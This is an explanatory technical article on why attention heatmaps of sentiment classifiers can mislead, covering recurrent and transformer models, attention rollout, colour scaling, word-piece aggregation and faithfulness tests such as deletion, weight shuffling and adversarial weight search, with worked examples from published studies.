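# When attention heatmaps of sentiment models mislead: idioms, comparatives and punctuation

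## What an attention heatmap of a sentiment classifier is

An attention heatmap is a copy of a text with colour behind the words. Darker colour means that the attention mechanism, one component of a neural network, gave the word a larger number. Researchers have drawn these maps for many kinds of language software, and very often for sentiment classifiers, which sort texts by whether they express a positive or a negative opinion. If a classifier labels a film review negative and the word "waste" is dark on the map, most people will conclude that "waste" is the reason. They are sometimes right, but to tell when, one has to know where the number comes from and what the network does with it afterwards.

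### The task and its data

A classifier may give one label to a whole review or one to each sentence. Gosai, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* that a single label for a long text can hide conflicting opinions, such as praise for the acting and complaints about the plot. Aspect classification avoids this by giving a separate label to each aspect, meaning each thing an opinion is about. In "great food but the service was dreadful!", the running example in Tang, Qin and Liu's *Aspect Level Sentiment Classification with Deep Memory Network* (2016), the correct label is positive for "food" and negative for "service".

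Four English datasets turn up again and again in work on heatmaps:

- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has 10,662 sentences with sentiment on a five-step scale; Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, dropped the neutral ones and merged the rest into positive and negative.
- IMDB has 50,000 film reviews, each positive or negative, and they are long: about 179 words on average in Jain and Wallace's version, against 19 for SST.
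- Yelp has customer reviews with one to five stars, 335,018 of them in the 2013 edition that Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, used.
- SemEval 2014 restaurants has review sentences with a separate label for each aspect, 3,608 labels for training and 1,120 for testing in the version of Tang and colleagues.

### From words to a verdict

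Most published case studies concern recurrent classifiers, which process a text one word at a time. Yang and colleagues' network is typical. It applies attention to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences of the document, but only the word-level part matters here.

The network first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of numbers (200 of them in this case) that it looks up in a table. A recurrent unit then passes over the vectors in order and keeps a running record of what it has met so far. The contents of that record at position $t$ are the hidden state $h_t$. Yang and colleagues use a gated recurrent unit, which updates the record like this:

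$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

Here $\tilde{h}_t$ is a candidate that the unit computes from the current word and the previous hidden state, $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and each entry of the gate $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1. Where the gate is near 0, the new hidden state is almost a copy of the previous one. A second unit processes the words from last to first, and the network joins the two units' results at each position into one hidden state of 100 numbers.

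Next comes attention. The network computes a score for each hidden state, turns the scores into attention weights, and adds up the hidden states in proportion to those weights:

$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t + b), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}, \qquad c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

Training sets the values of $W$, $b$ and $v$. The middle formula is the softmax function. It makes every attention weight positive and makes the weights sum to 1 over the text. The output layer sees only the sum $c$. For a choice between positive and negative it computes

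$$p(\text{positive}) = \sigma(w^\top c + b_o)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $w$ and $b_o$ again come from training. An attention heatmap is a picture of the $\alpha_t$.

The weights are relative because they always add up to the same total. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the weights, and even a text with no opinionated words has a darkest word in its heatmap.

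Aspect classifiers also need the aspect as an input. In *Attention-based LSTM for Aspect-level Sentiment Classification*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2016) attach a vector for the aspect to each hidden state before the scoring step, so the same sentence has one map for "food" and another for "service".

### A three-word example

As an example with invented figures, suppose the text is "dull but charming" and each hidden state has only two numbers, to keep the arithmetic short. Let $w = (4, -4)$ and $b_o = 0$.

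| Word | Score $e_t$ | $\exp(e_t)$ | Attention weight $\alpha_t$ | Hidden state $h_t$ | $w^\top h_t$ | $\alpha_t \times w^\top h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 1.61 | 5.0 | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.8 | −0.40 |
| but | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0.2 | (0.5, 0.3) | +0.8 | +0.16 |
| charming | 1.10 | 3.0 | 0.3 | (0.9, 0.1) | +3.2 | +0.96 |

The exponentials add up to 10, so the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The weighted sum of the hidden states is $c = (0.47, 0.29)$, which the output layer turns into $4 \times 0.47 - 4 \times 0.29 = 0.72$. The probability of positive sentiment is $\sigma(0.72) \approx 0.67$, so the verdict is positive.

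The last column adds up to the same 0.72 because the output layer is linear before its final squashing function, so $w^\top c$ equals the sum of the terms $\alpha_t (w^\top h_t)$. Each position's contribution is the product of $\alpha_t$ and $w^\top h_t$, and the heatmap shows only $\alpha_t$.

The factor missing from the map determines the sign of each word's contribution. "Dull" has half the attention weight and is by far the darkest word on the map, but it counted against the verdict, which was positive because of "charming". Reversing the signs in $w$ would make the verdict negative without changing the map. So a dark word may count toward either verdict, or toward neither if its hidden state has no effect on the output layer's score.

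Tang and colleagues run their attention step several times over the same sentence and print the weights for each of five rounds. One version of their model, which accounts for each word's distance from the aspect, correctly classifies the sentiment toward "food" as positive in the sentence about dreadful service. "Great" gets the largest weight, between 0.26 and 0.32, but "dreadful" comes second in every round with about 0.2. The weights alone don't show whether "dreadful" made the prediction less positive, had no effect, or indirectly helped the model reach it.

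### Whose content a weight multiplies

The word "but" expresses no opinion, yet it added 0.16 to the positive side. This can happen because the attention weight multiplies the hidden state at that position, and a hidden state usually carries information from other words. Under the update formula, if the gate is 0.1 in every component when the backward unit moves from "charming" to "but", nine tenths of the hidden state for "charming" passes directly into the hidden state for "but". The heatmap still colours "but" for the information that came from "charming".

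Yang and colleagues intend each hidden state to summarise the whole sentence, centred on one word, because a word's meaning depends on its neighbours. But this ties the colour on a word less closely to the word itself. When Tang and colleagues added attention to a recurrent aspect classifier, its accuracy on the restaurant data fell from 75.63 to 74.31 per cent. They suspected the cause was that attention was choosing among mixtures of words. One small drop is weak evidence for that explanation, but it led them to remove the recurrent unit and apply attention directly to the word vectors. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, later measured the similarity of hidden states within a text and found them close together.

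In some designs, information can also reach the output without passing through the attention step. In the classifier of Wang and colleagues, the output layer receives the weighted sum combined with the final word's hidden state, which the recurrent unit has built up over the entire sentence. The heatmap does not show what the hidden state contributes to the prediction by this route.

### Why the maps caught on

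Attention heatmaps are easy to make because the network already computes the attention weights, and plotting them takes only a few lines of code. Yang and colleagues wrote that attention often improves accuracy and also gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision. The gain in accuracy was modest. On the 2013 Yelp data, their network reached 68.2 per cent, compared with 67.0 for the same network with a plain average in place of learned weights.

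The heatmaps were also persuasive. Wang and colleagues explained their colour scale with the phrase "the darker the more important" and presented the maps as a way to see which words decide the polarity. In their example for the aspect "service", the colour falls on "fastest delivery times", where a person would put it. Yang and colleagues went beyond selected examples by collecting the attention weights of the word "good" across their Yelp test reviews and sorting them by star rating. The weights cluster near zero in one-star reviews and rise with the rating, while those for "bad" fall as the rating rises. This is decent evidence that the weights respond to context, but it doesn't show whether the model's verdict would have changed if the weight had gone to other words.

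In 2019, Jain and Wallace described attention as a near-universal component of neural networks for language and said that it was commonly read as an explanation of a model's predictions. They argued against that reading. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one.

### Faithful, plausible, and three different faults

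Much of the confusion about heatmaps comes from conflating faithful explanations with plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what drove the model's prediction, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on the distinction because either property can occur without the other. They regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as potentially the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the program made the forecast.

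They also invent a heatmap system to show how much the two can differ. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. People who work with this system will make better decisions because they can treat highlighted punctuation as a sign of an error, even though the highlights have no connection to how the classifier reached its answer.

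Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a testable claim about which parts of the input were more relevant than others. They add that reading any heatmap as an explanation assumes that the parts of a text contribute independently of each other. They do not endorse this assumption, and there is good reason to doubt it, since "not good" is hardly the sum of "not" and "good". They also think faithfulness can be a matter of degree, so a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but useless for question answering.

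When a heatmap looks wrong, or looks right and leads someone astray, any of three things may have happened.

The model may have misread the text. Without information about distance, the network of Tang and colleagues classified the food as negative in the sentence about dreadful service. In the last round of attention, it gave "dreadful" a weight of 0.43 and "great" a weight of 0.20. The heatmap fits this mistake well, and the problem is in the classifier.

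The heatmap may misrepresent how the model reached its prediction. Jain and Wallace show a scathing film review in which "waste" is shaded darkest and the model gives a positive label a probability of 0.01. When they moved the attention to other words, chiefly "was", and kept the rest of the network fixed, the probability stayed at 0.01. If that is a fair test, the original heatmap overstated the effect of "waste" on the prediction.

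Or the reader may misread the map. If the verdict on "food" is correct and "dreadful" is coloured, a reader may conclude that the network counted "dreadful" against the food, but the map does not show whether a word's influence was negative. Nor does colour on "but" show that conjunctions in general matter to the network.

These faults need different checks. Comparing the model's predictions with correct labels shows where the model misreads the text, without a heatmap. Testing whether a map misrepresents the model requires intervening in the model and observing the output. Readers can avoid misinterpreting the map only by knowing the formula behind it. The faults can also occur together, and a plausible map is then especially misleading because nothing about it prompts anyone to look further.

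### What sentiment systems run on in 2026

Most of the case studies use recurrent classifiers, but few people would build one now. According to Gosai and colleagues, recurrent networks with attention scored 90 to 93 per cent on standard film-review benchmarks, transformers 94 to 97, and large language models 97 to 98. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) describes the two usual methods. Developers either add a small output layer to an encoder (a transformer such as BERT that turns text into vectors) and train it on labelled examples, or prompt a generative language model for the label.

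Prompted language models outperform encoders in some studies but not in others. Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026), in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, prompted three commercial models with French product reviews and got 95.4 to 96.8 per cent right, compared with 92.2 per cent for an encoder that had not been trained on such reviews. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) reports that BERT models trained for the task outperformed prompted models on Turkish text. The newest option is the decision model, which takes a question with a closed list of answers and returns a probability for each. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, compared decision models with encoders on emotion labels. The best decision model scored about one point lower, on a 100-point scale, than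 encoders trained on the same dataset.

Sentiment models still misclassify text. The commercial models that Rajiv and colleagues tested labelled 14 to 21 of 250 positive French reviews as negative, and most of those reviews contained a word such as "mais" (but) or "problème". Customers can't use an attention heatmap to examine these errors because a closed service returns only a label or some probabilities, not attention weights. Piccolo and colleagues had to treat the closed systems in their comparison as black boxes for this reason. An attention heatmap requires a model that someone can run with access to its internals, which in practice often means an encoder.

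A transformer uses the same softmax and weighted sum as a recurrent classifier, but instead of a single row of weights, it computes a separate set for every position in the text, covering all the positions (in a generative model, only that position and earlier ones). A component called a head computes one square table of these weights. Each layer has several heads, and the layers are stacked, so from the second layer on, the vector at each position already mixes information from other positions. The basic version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a text of 20 tokens (the words and word pieces that a transformer works on) produces 144 tables of 400 weights, or 57,600 numbers. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes displays of single heads, either as lines between two copies of the text or as a coloured grid. A single strip of colour over 20 words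 can show only 20 of those numbers, or 20 averages, so whoever makes it has to choose which to show.

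## Finding out which weights the heatmap shows

Two people can take the same model and the same sentence and draw heatmaps that point to different words, without either of them making a mistake. They only have to pick different weights, or colour the same weights differently. So a reader has a few questions to settle before making anything of the colours:

- Which set of weights is it? A model may compute attention separately for each aspect, in several rounds (called hops), or in many layers and heads.
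- Did someone average, add or multiply several sets, or choose one by hand?
- If the model splits words into pieces, how did the weights of the pieces become one weight per word?
- Do the colours stand for the weights themselves, or did the plotting code rescale them, for instance by the largest weight in the text?

The caption or the code should answer all of these. If neither does, it is hard to say what the map is evidence of.

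### Five hops over one sentence

The aspect classifier of Tang and colleagues is a good one to practise on, because it is small and they print every weight. They call it a deep memory network. The memory is just the list of word vectors in the sentence, without the aspect word. In hop $k$ the network scores every vector $m_i$ in the memory, turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ with a softmax, and passes on a new vector $u_k$:

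$$g_i^{(k)} = \tanh(W[m_i; u_{k-1}] + b), \qquad u_k = \sum_i \alpha_i^{(k)} m_i + L\,u_{k-1}$$

The semicolon joins two vectors end to end, and $u_0$ is the aspect vector. Hop 1 therefore scores the words against the aspect alone. Hop 2 scores them against a mixture of the aspect and whatever hop 1 collected, so its weights can differ from hop 1's even though all hops share $W$, $b$ and $L$. The last $u_k$ goes to the output layer.

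For "great food but the service was dreadful!" and the aspect "service", the weights are:

| Hop | great | food | but | the | was | dreadful | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
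| 5 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

The network correctly predicts negative. Someone who saw only hop 1 would probably conclude that it cannot distinguish "dreadful" from "but" or an exclamation mark, while someone who saw only hop 2 would think it had easily picked out the right word. Averaging over the five hops gives "dreadful" 0.36 and "great" 0.17, which hides that the two words started with equal weights.

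A heatmap of hop 5, the last hop, shows only part of the calculation, because $u_5$ also contains what the earlier hops collected, carried forward by the term $L\,u_{k-1}$. The extra hops do improve the classifier, raising accuracy on the restaurant reviews from 76.10 per cent with one hop to 80.14 with five.

The formula also limits how dark any word can get. Because $\tanh$ keeps every score between −1 and 1, no weight can be more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times another in the same hop. With seven words in the memory, the largest possible weight is about 0.55, and with forty it is about 0.16. If this network produces a pale map for a long sentence, the paleness may be due more to the $\tanh$ than to the sentence.

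### When an odd map points to a real error

For "food", the same network makes the mistake described earlier and predicts negative, unless it also uses word distance. These are the hop 5 weights of the most relevant words:

| Word | "service", no distance | "food", no distance | "food", with distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| but | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| dreadful | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
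| ! | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| **Prediction** | negative (right) | negative (wrong) | positive (right) |

The first two columns are nearly the same. Without distance, changing the aspect from "service" to "food" hardly moved the weights, and the prediction did not change either. Here the strange map is a useful clue to an error in the model, and the comparison between aspects makes it much easier to spot than the "food" map alone. Tang and colleagues suspected that the network lacked information about where words stand, and the third column supports them. It doesn't prove that the weight on "dreadful" caused the error, because adding distance changed more than the weights. (Distance is no cure for everything: the improved model still fails on the idiom "to die for" and on some comparisons.)

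In the version with distance, the printed weights don't include the distance factor. Before applying these weights, the network multiplies each word vector by $1 - l_i/n$, where $l_i$ is the number of steps from the aspect and $n$ is the length of the sentence. If the exclamation mark counts as a word, $n$ is 8, so for the aspect "food" the factor is 0.875 for "great" and 0.375 for "dreadful". Multiplying these by the hop 5 weights gives 0.28 and 0.07. On the heatmap, "great" has 1.7 times the weight of "dreadful", but in the sum its original vector is multiplied by almost four times as much.

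In *CAN*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained one network to detect which aspects a review mentions and to classify the sentiment toward each. The network computes separate attention weights for each task, so one sentence has two maps for an aspect such as "service". When a sentence doesn't mention an aspect, the detection weights for that aspect often fall on words like "the" and "was". A reader who mistook such a map for a sentiment map would think the model had made a serious mistake. The paper also shows three models' sentiment maps for one sentence, and these differ a good deal, so the caption has to name the model too.

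### From 144 tables to one strip

Each of BERT-base's 144 attention tables has one row per token, and the weights in each row sum to 1. A text of 20 tokens therefore yields 2,880 rows, and a heatmap of the text could show any one of them.

BERT-style classifiers put an extra token, the classification token, in front of the text, and the output layer usually uses only the vector at that position after the last layer. Only that token's row in the last layer can then affect the prediction, which is a good reason to prefer it to the other rows. This still leaves 12 rows, one per head, which people usually average. If the output layer instead averages the vectors at all positions, as in some transformers, every row in the last layer can affect the prediction.

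Averaging can hide a large weight in a single head. If one head puts 0.90 on "dreadful" and the other eleven put 0.02 on it, the average is 0.09. Showing only the first head would exaggerate the layer's attention to the word, since the layer combines the results of all twelve. A heatmap of a single head can illustrate well what that head does, but a reader should ask how many others the author looked at before choosing it.

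Another drawback of the last layer is that the vectors it mixes have already been mixed eleven times, so weight on the position of "film" may be weight on information from "dull". In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. In their examples, the classification token's attention weights were almost uniform above layer three. They proposed tracing the weights back through the layers to the input.

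### Attention rollout

Their simpler method is attention rollout. Besides mixing vectors by attention, each layer of a transformer adds the result to the vector already at that position, through what engineers call a residual connection. Rollout treats the two parts as equal. It averages the heads of layer $l$ into one table $W_l$, mixes that half and half with the identity matrix $I$ (which stands for every position keeping its own content), and multiplies the layers together:

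$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}, \qquad \tilde{A}_1 = A_1$$

The heatmap is the row of the classification token in the final $\tilde{A}$.

This example uses an invented two-layer model and the text "dull film", preceded by the classification token. The first three rows below are from layer 1. In layer 2, only the classification token's row matters.

| Row | Weights on (classification token, dull, film) | After mixing with $I$ |
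|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, classification token | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Layer 1, dull | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) |
| Layer 1, film | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.4, 0.55) |
| Layer 2, classification token | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) |

A map of the last layer would show "film" at 0.6 and "dull" at 0.2. Rollout adds up every route from "dull" to the classification token in layer 2. The route through the classification token in layer 1 contributes $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$, the route that stays at "dull" contributes $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$, and the route through "film" contributes $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$, for a total of 0.38. The same sum for "film" is 0.235, so rollout ranks "dull" above "film". The remaining 0.385 belongs to the classification token. Many plots leave that token out, and if they also rescale the other weights to sum to 1, "dull" rises to 0.62.

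*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists rollout as one of two standard ways to score the input words of a transformer. Rollout takes little compute and roughly addresses the problem of mixed vectors, but it may not give better heatmaps for sentiment. On the verb task, Abnar and Zuidema replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word marker and measured the effect on the predicted probability. The rank correlation between this effect and the attention weights was 0.29 for the last layer alone and 0.71 for rollout. Their sentiment test used 100 sentences from SST and compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's vector. The correlation was 0.09 for the last layer and 0.13 for rollout, so both were close to useless by that measure.

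Rollout also did poorly in later tests on sentiment. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, found a correlation of −0.24 between rollout and gradients for BERT on SST, against 0.77 for a version that also accounts for vector sizes and more of each layer's components. They cite earlier measurements suggesting that positions keep far more of their own content than the fixed half that rollout assumes. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, removed the top-ranked words from reviews and scored each method by how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Rollout did worse than plain last-layer attention on three datasets (0.33 against 0.42 on Amazon reviews) and about the same on IMDB. They also used each method to rank the words once for the predicted class and once for another. Both attention methods gave the same ranking each time, as expected, since attention weights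 have no sign.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, point out that rollout ignores what a layer does to a vector before and after the weighted sum. They also work out what happens when the rows of the final table become similar, which they measure by taking the two rows that differ most, adding up the sizes of the differences and halving the total. If the result is near 0, every position has almost the same map, so the classification token's map is nearly identical to a comma's. In their models, which predict a person's age from blood measurements and other data, the rows became more alike as depth increased. Those are not language models, so the size of this effect in a sentiment classifier would have to be measured separately.

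In generative models, no position can draw on later ones, so weight piles up at the start of the text. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will have the same bias unless it is corrected. In the question-answering tests of *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025), rollout scored only 0.147 at locating the relevant text, compared with 0.113 for a random ranking and 0.601 for the best method.

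### Accumulated attention

Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020), in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, got a more encouraging picture from a similar method. Their transformer has six layers of eight heads and, on top, a single row of attention weights like that of a recurrent classifier. They start with one unit of attention at the top, divide it among the positions according to that row, and pass it down each head separately:

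$$A^{l}_{h(i)} = \sum_j \alpha^{(l)}_{h(i \to j)}\, A^{l+1}_{h(j)}$$

Here $\alpha^{(l)}_{h(i \to j)}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to position $i$ when it updates position $j$. At the bottom, the weights from the eight heads are added up to give each word's accumulated attention.

They trained one model on SST with five sentiment classes and another on transcripts of people telling emotional stories from their lives. Emotional words ranked highest in both: "sorry", "painful" and "unsatisfying" for the film reviews, "congratulations" and "comfortable" for the stories. They checked this against a lexicon of nearly 14,000 words that volunteers had rated from unpleasant to pleasant. Accumulated attention was high at both ends of the scale and lower in the middle, and this U shape was statistically clear for both models. Gradient scores did not show it.

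This is good evidence that the weights in these models go to emotional words on average, but weaker evidence about any single heatmap, because the scores are averages over all of a word's occurrences. The scores also have no sign, so "painful" and "comfortable" can score equally high. The method leaves out the feed-forward layers and the residual connections, whereas rollout at least roughly approximates the residual connections. Wu and colleagues also put the scores through a softmax as a last step, which changes their proportions. Accumulated scores of 0.2 and 0.1 end up in the ratio 1.1 to 1, while 2 and 1 end up at 2.7 to 1.

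More importantly, they did not remove any words to see whether the prediction changed. Agreement with a lexicon makes the maps plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful. Two of the three authors, Wu and Ong, ran a removal test the next year in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021). They applied the tracing to BERT on four sentiment datasets and deleted words in order of their accumulated attention. Accuracy fell at about the same rate as when they deleted words at random, and three methods based on other signals did clearly better. This does not overturn the earlier result, which came from a different model, but I would not rely on an accumulated-attention map of BERT without a removal test.

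They also trained each model a second time from a different random start. The accumulated scores of the two copies correlated at 0.85 for SST and 0.73 for Yelp, so part of any one heatmap depends on the random start.

### Putting words back together

Wu and Ong's table of the lowest-ranked words contains "ka", "el" and "lo", which look like word fragments. BERT splits words outside its fixed vocabulary into pieces, each with its own attention weight, and someone has to turn those weights into one for the whole word.

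Suppose a model splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", with weights 0.05, 0.12 and 0.04, and keeps "plot" as a single token with weight 0.10. Adding the pieces gives "unwatchable" 0.21, about twice the weight of "plot". Taking the largest piece gives it 0.12, which is still more than "plot". But "plot" is the darker word if the heatmap uses the mean of the pieces (0.07) or the first piece alone (0.05). Adding is the natural choice for attention weights because it keeps the total at 1, but it favours words that break into many pieces. These are often rare words, and the rarest words in a review are often its most colourful, so the effect is easy to mistake for sensitivity to sentiment.

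### What the colour scale does

The last step is to turn numbers into shades. Hu and colleagues print a nearly even map for the sentence "A thai restaurant out of rice during dinner?", which their model wrongly called neutral. The weights they show lie between 0.10 and 0.13. With nine tokens, counting the question mark, a perfectly even split would be 0.11 each. This is how dark each weight would look under three common scales:

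| Weight | Fixed scale from 0 to 1 | Divided by the largest weight | Stretched from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 77% | 0% |
| 0.11 | 11% | 85% | 33% |
| 0.12 | 12% | 92% | 67% |
| 0.13 | 13% | 100% | 100% |

On the first scale the sentence looks blank, and on the second almost everything is dark. On the third, some words are white and one has the deepest colour available, so a reader would naturally try to explain why the model gave that word so much weight. Hu and colleagues, who had the numbers, sensibly concluded that the weights were even because the sentence has no explicit opinion word.

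Rescaling is useful because it makes small weights visible in long texts. In a film review of 179 words the even share is 0.0056, and a word with nine times that share would still be invisible on a scale from 0 to 1. But rescaling also means that colours are no longer comparable between texts. Dividing by the largest weight gives the 0.13 in the restaurant question the same shade as the 0.52 that "dreadful" gets in hop 1 when Tang and colleagues' network uses distance to classify "service". A quick fix is to multiply each weight by the number of tokens the attention is spread over. The 0.13 is then about 1.2 times the even share and the 0.52 about 3.6 times.

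Some figures mark only the highest-scoring words instead of shading every word by its score. Han and colleagues colour tokens with a relevance score above 0.5, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) marks the top 10 per cent. These figures are easier to read, but a cut-off can make words with nearly equal scores look completely different. In the restaurant question, a rule that marked one token in nine would leave a word unmarked even though it was only 0.01 below the top word.

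Readers can misjudge a heatmap even when its scale is not misleading. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, gave 50 people 150 review sentences with random colours and asked how important a given word had been to the model. The ratings depended on the colour, but also on factors that should not have mattered, including the word's length and sentiment. Short words got lower ratings at the same shade, so readers presumably underrate punctuation marks too. In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that the colours of neighbouring words also shift the rating. Replacing the shading with a bar chart removed the effect of word length in the first study, and a bar chart also has a numbered axis.

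## Testing whether the highlighted words affect the prediction

A well-presented heatmap can still highlight words that had little effect on the prediction. Testing for this requires changing something and seeing whether the output changes. Researchers have tried changing the words, the attention weights, the hidden states and the whole model. These changes affect different parts of the calculation, so the same heatmap can pass one test and fail another.

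Most of the tests date from 2019, when researchers still usually studied recurrent classifiers. People now run variants of these tests on large language models.

### Comparing the map with other measures of importance

The simplest test is to delete one word from the text, run the model again and record how much the output changes. Repeating this for every word gives each one a leave-one-out score. If the heatmap correctly shows which words affect the prediction, words with large attention weights should also have large leave-one-out scores.

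Jain and Wallace measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in a text that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Jain and Wallace also compared attention with gradients. The table shows their averages for a recurrent classifier. For gradients, it also shows averages for a classifier without context, in which each position holds information only from its own word.

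| Dataset and label | Leave-one-out, recurrent | Gradient, recurrent | Gradient, no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, negative | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| SST, positive | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| IMDB, negative | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| IMDB, positive | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

A τ of 0.27 means that attention and deletion rank about 64 of every 100 pairs of words in the same order, compared with the 50 expected by chance. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than either did with attention, by a τ of 0.2 to 0.25 on average across all the datasets in the study.

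The high figures in the last column are partly built in. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. If $x_t$ is the size of the input at word $t$, the output layer's score then responds to it as

$$\frac{\partial (w^\top c)}{\partial x_t} = \sum_s \alpha_s\, w^\top \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

In a model without context, word $t$ affects only its own hidden state, so its gradient has a single term with $\alpha_t$ as a factor, which guarantees some agreement with attention. In a recurrent classifier, the word affects every hidden state, so its gradient includes attention weights from the whole text. This can't fully explain the difference, because leave-one-out scores, which are computed without holding the attention weights fixed, also agreed better with attention in the models without context, by about 0.375 on average. The mixing of words in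 the recurrent unit seems to be a large part of the problem.

A low τ is weaker evidence against a heatmap than it looks, because τ depends almost entirely on the order of words that no reader would look at. A review of 179 words has 15,931 pairs of words, and only ten of them pair two of the five darkest words. Someone who cares about the dark words should check those directly.

Leave-one-out scores and gradients are not definitive measures of a word's importance either. If a review contains both "boring" and "dreadful", deleting either one may barely change the prediction, and both words then get a leave-one-out score near zero. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a word, which may be a poor guide to the effect of deleting it. Jain and Wallace accept that neither measure is the ground truth and that how strongly attention should correlate with them is a matter of judgement.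 Leave-one-out has the practical advantage of needing only the model's output, so it works on closed services that return probabilities.

### Shuffling the weights

Another test is to shuffle the attention weights randomly across positions, keep the text, hidden states and output layer fixed, and compute the output again. Jain and Wallace did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the predicted probability. A large change would mean that the prediction depends on which positions get which weights.

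Their best-known example is the scathing review described earlier, whose writer calls the film a "waste of time". Shuffling the weights changed the probability of a positive label, originally 0.01, by a median of only 0.006. The τ between attention and gradients was 0.29 for this review. They found that shuffling also made little difference in many other texts where one word had a very large weight.

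An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose two networks read a text whose whole content is "a waste of time". In the first, the hidden states are nearly equal, so their values of $w^\top h_t$ are too. In the second, each hidden state reflects only its own word.

| Word | Original weight | Shuffled weight | $w^\top h_t$, nearly equal states | $w^\top h_t$, separate states |
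|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 0.80 | −4.4 | +0.1 |
| waste | 0.80 | 0.05 | −4.6 | −6.0 |
| of | 0.05 | 0.10 | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| time | 0.10 | 0.05 | −4.5 | +0.2 |
| **Probability of positive, original weights** | | | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| **Probability of positive, shuffled weights** | | | 0.012 | 0.45 |

The two networks have the same heatmap and almost the same prediction, but shuffling the attention weights greatly changes the prediction of only one. In the other, the states are nearly equal. The output score is a weighted average of four numbers between −4.7 and −4.4, so the probability stays between 0.009 and 0.012 whatever the weights are.

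The word "waste" may still have mattered in that network. All four hidden states may be so negative because the recurrent unit has spread the effect of "waste" to its neighbours. The failed test shows only that the weights made no difference at the final step. Testing the effect of the word itself would require deleting it from the text.

Shuffling can also appear to have little effect because the function that turns the output score into a probability is almost flat near 0 and 1. If the "waste of time" review moved from 0.010 to 0.016, its output score rose by about 0.5. The same rise from a probability of 0.5 would give 0.62. Recording the change in the score as well is therefore useful, especially for reviews as one-sided as this one.

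Some heatmaps do pass this test. In one of Jain and Wallace's medical datasets, where the model decides whether a hospital record belongs to a patient with diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed positive predictions a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are almost enough to determine the label, and that the prediction changes sharply when those words lose their weight.

### Searching for another map with the same output

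Random shuffles may miss the weights that give the strongest evidence against a heatmap, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them. For each text, they looked for attention weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69.

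This search produced the alternative map of the "waste of time" review, which puts most of its weight on "was". For many texts, the weights the search found were close to the maximum distance from the original. Maps with a single very dark word were only slightly harder to replace than other maps.

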